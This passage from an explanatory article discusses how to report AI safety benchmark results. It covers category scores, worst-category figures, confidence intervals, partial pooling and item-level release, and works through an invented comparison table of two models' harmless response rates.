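| Very Good | less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate |

A relative grade partly accounts for some hazards being harder than others. Suppose the reference system fails on 4% of prompts about one hazard and 0.5% about another, and a model fails on 1% of both. The model would be graded Very Good on the first and only Fair on the second, although the percentages alone would make it look equally safe on both. But the grade also depends on the reference system, so a model can get a good grade on a hazard that the reference system handles badly.

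In its first grades, published in December 2024, MLCommons rated no system Excellent overall. It rated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o Good. Those models are now old, so the grades are weak evidence about current ones.

AIR-Bench 2024 is much more detailed, with 5,694 prompts across 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. A reader can look up a specific type of harm, but each score is imprecise because a category has only about 18 prompts on average. If a model refuses 90% of the prompts in a category of 18, the standard error of that score is about 7 percentage points. The broader groups of categories are more reliable for comparing models, though the narrow ones are better for finding prompts to examine.

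SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten unsafe requests in each, so its micro and macro averages are the same. But a model that fails on 10% of all requests in a category has a 35% chance of showing no failures on a sample of ten. SORRY-Bench reports the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfils, so lower is better, whereas AIR-Bench reports refusals, so higher is better.

All three benchmarks test responses to hazardous prompts and leave out over-refusal, so their grades need a separate test of acceptable requests beside them.

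## What should be reported beside the mean?

Much of the case for reporting results by category comes from research on fairness. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. On a test with only light-skinned faces, the same system would have scored far above 90%.

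In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that developers publish a short report with each model and break its results down by group. Today's model cards take their name from that paper. Also in 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For a table of harmful prompts, the equivalent is the lowest category score:

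$$\min_k s_k$$

In the invented table this is 95% for model A, on fraud, and 80% for model B, on drugs.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that AI evaluations in general break down results by any task feature that researchers expect, or have already found, to affect performance. They also want authors to explain how they combined the scores and to publish the result on every item. In one of their examples, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but it missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, even though the missed cancers are a reason to use both.

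Each addition to the mean lets readers check something different:

| Addition | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Category scores, with item counts and intervals | Where the failures are, and whether chance could explain a change |
| The worst category, by name | How badly the model does on its weakest subject |
| The weights | Whether a different mix of items would change the order |
| The flagging rule, in the caption | What a mark means, and how many marks to expect by chance |
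| Results on each item | Paired comparisons, other ways of grouping the items, and mistakes in the grading |

In the invented table, a small change in the category weights would reverse the ranking. Drug prompts make up 10% of the test, and B's micro average is 0.1 points higher than A's. If drug prompts made up more than about 10.6%, with the other four categories in the same proportions to each other, A's average would be higher. A reader who knows the weights and the category scores can work this out quickly.

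The caption should give the number of comparisons along with the flagging rule, because testing more cells produces more false flags. An author who doesn't correct for multiple comparisons can at least report the chance of a false flag.

### What current guidance asks for

The seventh item of the NeurIPS author checklist covers statistical significance. According to Williams, this item is mainly about error bars for each method and doesn't account for paired comparisons. Authors could therefore print a "±" beside every score without giving an interval for any difference. He points out that medicine and psychology already require authors to follow reporting guidelines when they submit a paper.

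*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A second model answers 87 correctly, but the two intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.

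That conclusion is right for 100 questions, but requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test in general. If the same two models had scored 83% and 87% on 700 questions each, their intervals would still overlap, from about 84.5% to 85.8%, but the difference would be 2.1 standard errors, which is significant by the usual rule. Tables that compare models therefore need an interval for the difference as well as one for each score.

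In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. The third of the draft's three parts covers how to analyse and report results, and ISED describes its own advice as consistent with the draft. In July, NIST also released *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft of templates for public documents about AI systems.

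NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), published in February, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different meanings of performance, or "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty". On the second problem, Executive Gov, a news site about US government technology, explains that a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is different from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A table should therefore make clear which one it reports.

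An appendix to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories' model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). External validity means that the results hold in real conditions. An overall mean is weak evidence of external validity if users ask about a different mix of subjects from the one in the test. Category scores let a company that uses the model check how it scored on the subjects its own users ask about.

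The Network, whose ten members include the EU, the United States and Japan, also advises evaluators to check whether the thing they are measuring has sub-components and, if so, to measure them separately. But its document is mainly about tests of ability and leaves out refusal tests, so it doesn't directly cover tables of harmless response rates.

### When the categories are small

A common objection to category scores is that small categories are noisy. Burnell and colleagues accept that a striking result in a small subset of the data may be due to chance. They suggest including many varied items, correcting for multiple comparisons and, where possible, choosing the categories before looking at the results. Printing the number of items and an interval in each row also helps readers see which scores are uncertain.

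The worst category's score needs more care, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, just as a bold score tends to be too high. If a model's true rate is 96% in each of 16 categories, and the developer tests it on 200 prompts per category, the lowest score will average about 93.4%. With 50 prompts per category, it will be lower still. Testing that category again on new prompts removes the bias.

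Statisticians have another remedy, partial pooling, which moves each category's result towards the mean of all the categories and moves small categories furthest. It relies on a hierarchical model, which treats the true changes in the categories as draws from one distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If category $k$ has a measured change of $d_k$ with a standard error of $SE_k$, and the errors and the distribution are both normal, the pooled estimate is

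$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE_k^2}\,d_k + \frac{SE_k^2}{\tau^2+SE_k^2}\,\mu$$

The analyst estimates $\tau$ from how much more the measured changes vary than their standard errors would explain. A large category has a small standard error, so its estimate stays very close to its own measured change. If the categories vary no more than expected by chance, $\tau$ is close to zero and every estimate is near the mean.

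In the invented table, $\tau$ is about 7.6 points and $\mu$ is about −1.9. Pooling reduces the fall on drugs from 16.0 points to 13.9 and moves the other four results by 0.1 points or less. The fall on drugs remains large after pooling because it is big enough on its own to raise the estimate of $\tau$ greatly.

But pooling can hide a true outlier when there are many categories and nearly all of them are alike. Suppose 15 of 16 categories haven't changed, one has really fallen by 10 points, and each measured change has a standard error of 3 points. A typical estimate of $\tau$ would then be 2.5 points, and pooling would shrink a measured fall of 10 points to about 4.5. The measured fall is more than three standard errors from zero, so the raw figure would be the better warning.

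Williams compared a language model with a smaller network on sentences that mix two languages, and one high result may be due to luck. The language model was right on 64 of the 94 Turkish-English sentence pairs on which the two disagreed, or 68%. For the other ten pairs of languages, the share was between 45% and 55%. Williams fitted a hierarchical model to all 11. Its most likely settings are equivalent to adding about 196 disagreements, with the language model right on 52% of them, which would reduce the Turkish-English figure from 68% to 57%. But the data leave the size of this reduction very uncertain, and other plausible settings give anything from 53% to 65%. Testing more Turkish-English sentences would be a better way to find out whether the result was luck.

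Williams warns that a hierarchical model assumes the tasks come from a common distribution, which is unreasonable if their scores aren't comparable. The warning applies to safety categories with different grading rules, and probably also to a category the developer has just trained the model to handle differently. For tests with numerical scores, he models the differences between tasks with a t-distribution, which allows more extreme values than a normal distribution and so pulls a true outlier less toward the mean. In a safety table, a pooled estimate is useful as an extra column, but the raw score and its item count should stay.

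### Readers who want one number

Many readers have to choose one model and would prefer one score. Competitions also need one score to award a prize, even when, as Pavão notes, the winner isn't significantly better than other entrants. Burnell and colleagues also consider a summary useful for comparison at a glance, and they ask for breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" it.

Readers can use category scores to calculate a more useful single number. Suppose a bank expects 80% of the harmful requests to its chatbot to be about fraud and 20% to be hateful. With those weights, A scores 95.8% and B scores 98.3%. An advice service for drug users might expect 60% drugs, 30% self-harm and 10% hate, which gives A 96.9% and B only 87.5%. From the published micro averages, 96.6% and 96.7%, both buyers would have concluded that the models were equally safe.

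A buyer who can't estimate the mix could set a minimum for every category and then choose the model with the highest mean among those that pass. With a minimum of 90%, B fails on drugs. The upper end of its interval there is about 85%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Publishing the result on each item

Item-level results allow the most checks but are the least common addition. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their evaluation results. They say this is partly because cleaning and documenting the data takes work, and partly because researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. But the Stanford developers of HELM, a suite of language tests, did release results for every item and every model.

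Item-level results let other researchers look for patterns that the original researchers didn't consider. In one of Burnell and colleagues' examples, an image classifier was excellent at recognising ships and horses, but it relied on the background or on watermarks that named the source of the picture. It would have failed on photographs without those clues, and nobody could have seen this from the score alone. Item-level results can also show which items are hard. In AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

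The main objection is contamination. If a benchmark's questions are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without the ability that the test measures. The Network recommends keeping the questions, the answers or both private. ISED argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training data. A model's score on the public part can then be checked against its score on the private part.

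Much of the benefit doesn't require publishing the questions, however. An author can release a file that lists an anonymous number for each item, its category, and whether each model passed or failed. Readers can then run paired tests and compute new averages, although they can't check the grading. Williams's paper uses an even shorter format, with four counts for each pair of languages: the items both models got right, those both got wrong, those only the first got right, and those only the second got right.

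Outside bodies can also run the tests and keep the questions private. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on private datasets, initially in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participating developers learn how their models perform across multiple domains, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Scale AI has withheld the 600 chemistry questions in DualChem, which could have both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports an accuracy of roughly 67% for the best of about 30 models. The questions cover several areas, such as molecular design and synthesis, and publishing a score for each area wouldn't reveal the questions either.

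Detailed safety results can also help people with bad intentions find a model's weaknesses. ISED advises evaluators to withhold anything that would help someone misuse a model, such as the prompts that got round its safeguards. It distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and both from the developer, who may need all the details to fix the problem.

This is a good reason to withhold prompts, but a weaker one to withhold category scores. If a model helps with one in five harmful drug requests, anyone who tries ten or twenty of them will find the weakness. A company deciding whether to use the model is less likely to run that test, so it gains more from the published score. Publishing scores is riskier for narrow categories within a subject like biological weapons, where a low score could show an expert the one step the model can help with. A developer could reasonably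 publish one score for the whole subject and give the details only to trusted bodies.

### The cost of more categories

Printing category scores takes little work if the items already have labels. Otherwise somebody has to label them, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge can be laborious. Detailed tables also take up space, though authors can put them in an appendix or online.

Making every category precise takes many more prompts. A developer with 16 categories who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 97% in any given category needs about 61,000 prompts per model. For a fall from 98% to 93%, about 4,300 are enough. A model that fails on 2% of those would leave about 86 responses for people to read, which is manageable. A developer who can't run enough prompts to detect small regressions in every category can therefore still look for large ones.

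The Network tells evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, and leaves open whether to use cheaper versions of tests. Burnell and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of breaking down results against the consequences of a failure. On that principle, a developer should devote most of its extra prompts to subjects such as weapons and suicide, where even a one-point fall matters.

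### The invented table, redrawn

The table below shows the harmless response rate, followed by the number of failures in brackets, with categories listed from the largest fall to the largest gain. The 95% intervals treat the two models' prompts as separate samples. A change is flagged if its interval excludes zero. If no category had really changed, the chance of at least one false flag among the five would be 23%.

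| Category | Prompts | Model A (old) | Model B (new) | Change, in points (95% interval) | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 200 | 96% (8) | 80% (40) | −16.0 (−22.2 to −9.8) | worse |
| Hate | 400 | 99% (4) | 99.5% (2) | +0.5 (−0.7 to +1.7) | |
| Self-harm | 200 | 98% (4) | 98.5% (3) | +0.5 (−2.1 to +3.1) | |
| Weapons | 200 | 99% (2) | 99.5% (1) | +0.5 (−1.2 to +2.2) | |
| Fraud | 1,000 | 95% (50) | 98% (20) | +3.0 (+1.4 to +4.6) | better |
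| Micro average (weighted by prompts) | 2,000 | 96.6% (68) | 96.7% (66) | +0.1 (−1.0 to +1.2) | |
| Macro average (equal weights) | | 97.4% | 95.1% | −2.3 (−3.7 to −0.9) | worse |
| Worst category | | 95% (fraud) | 80% (drugs) | | |

The highest-score rule put five of B's scores in bold, but the new table flags only B's lead on fraud. The failure counts now show how few prompts separate the models on weapons and on the micro average, and the interval shows that a 2-point fall on self-harm is still possible.

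The first row now shows the drop in the drugs score, and B's score there appears again as its worst-category score. With the averages side by side, readers can also see that the choice of weights decides which model has the higher average. A developer might still release B, for example if hardly anyone will ask it about drugs, but would have to justify that decision openly.

Reporting all this adds one column and one row to the original table. Another column, counting the prompts that only B failed, would allow paired comparisons. With the 34 such drug prompts assumed earlier, the paired interval for the change is −21.4 to −10.6 points, slightly narrower than the interval in the table.
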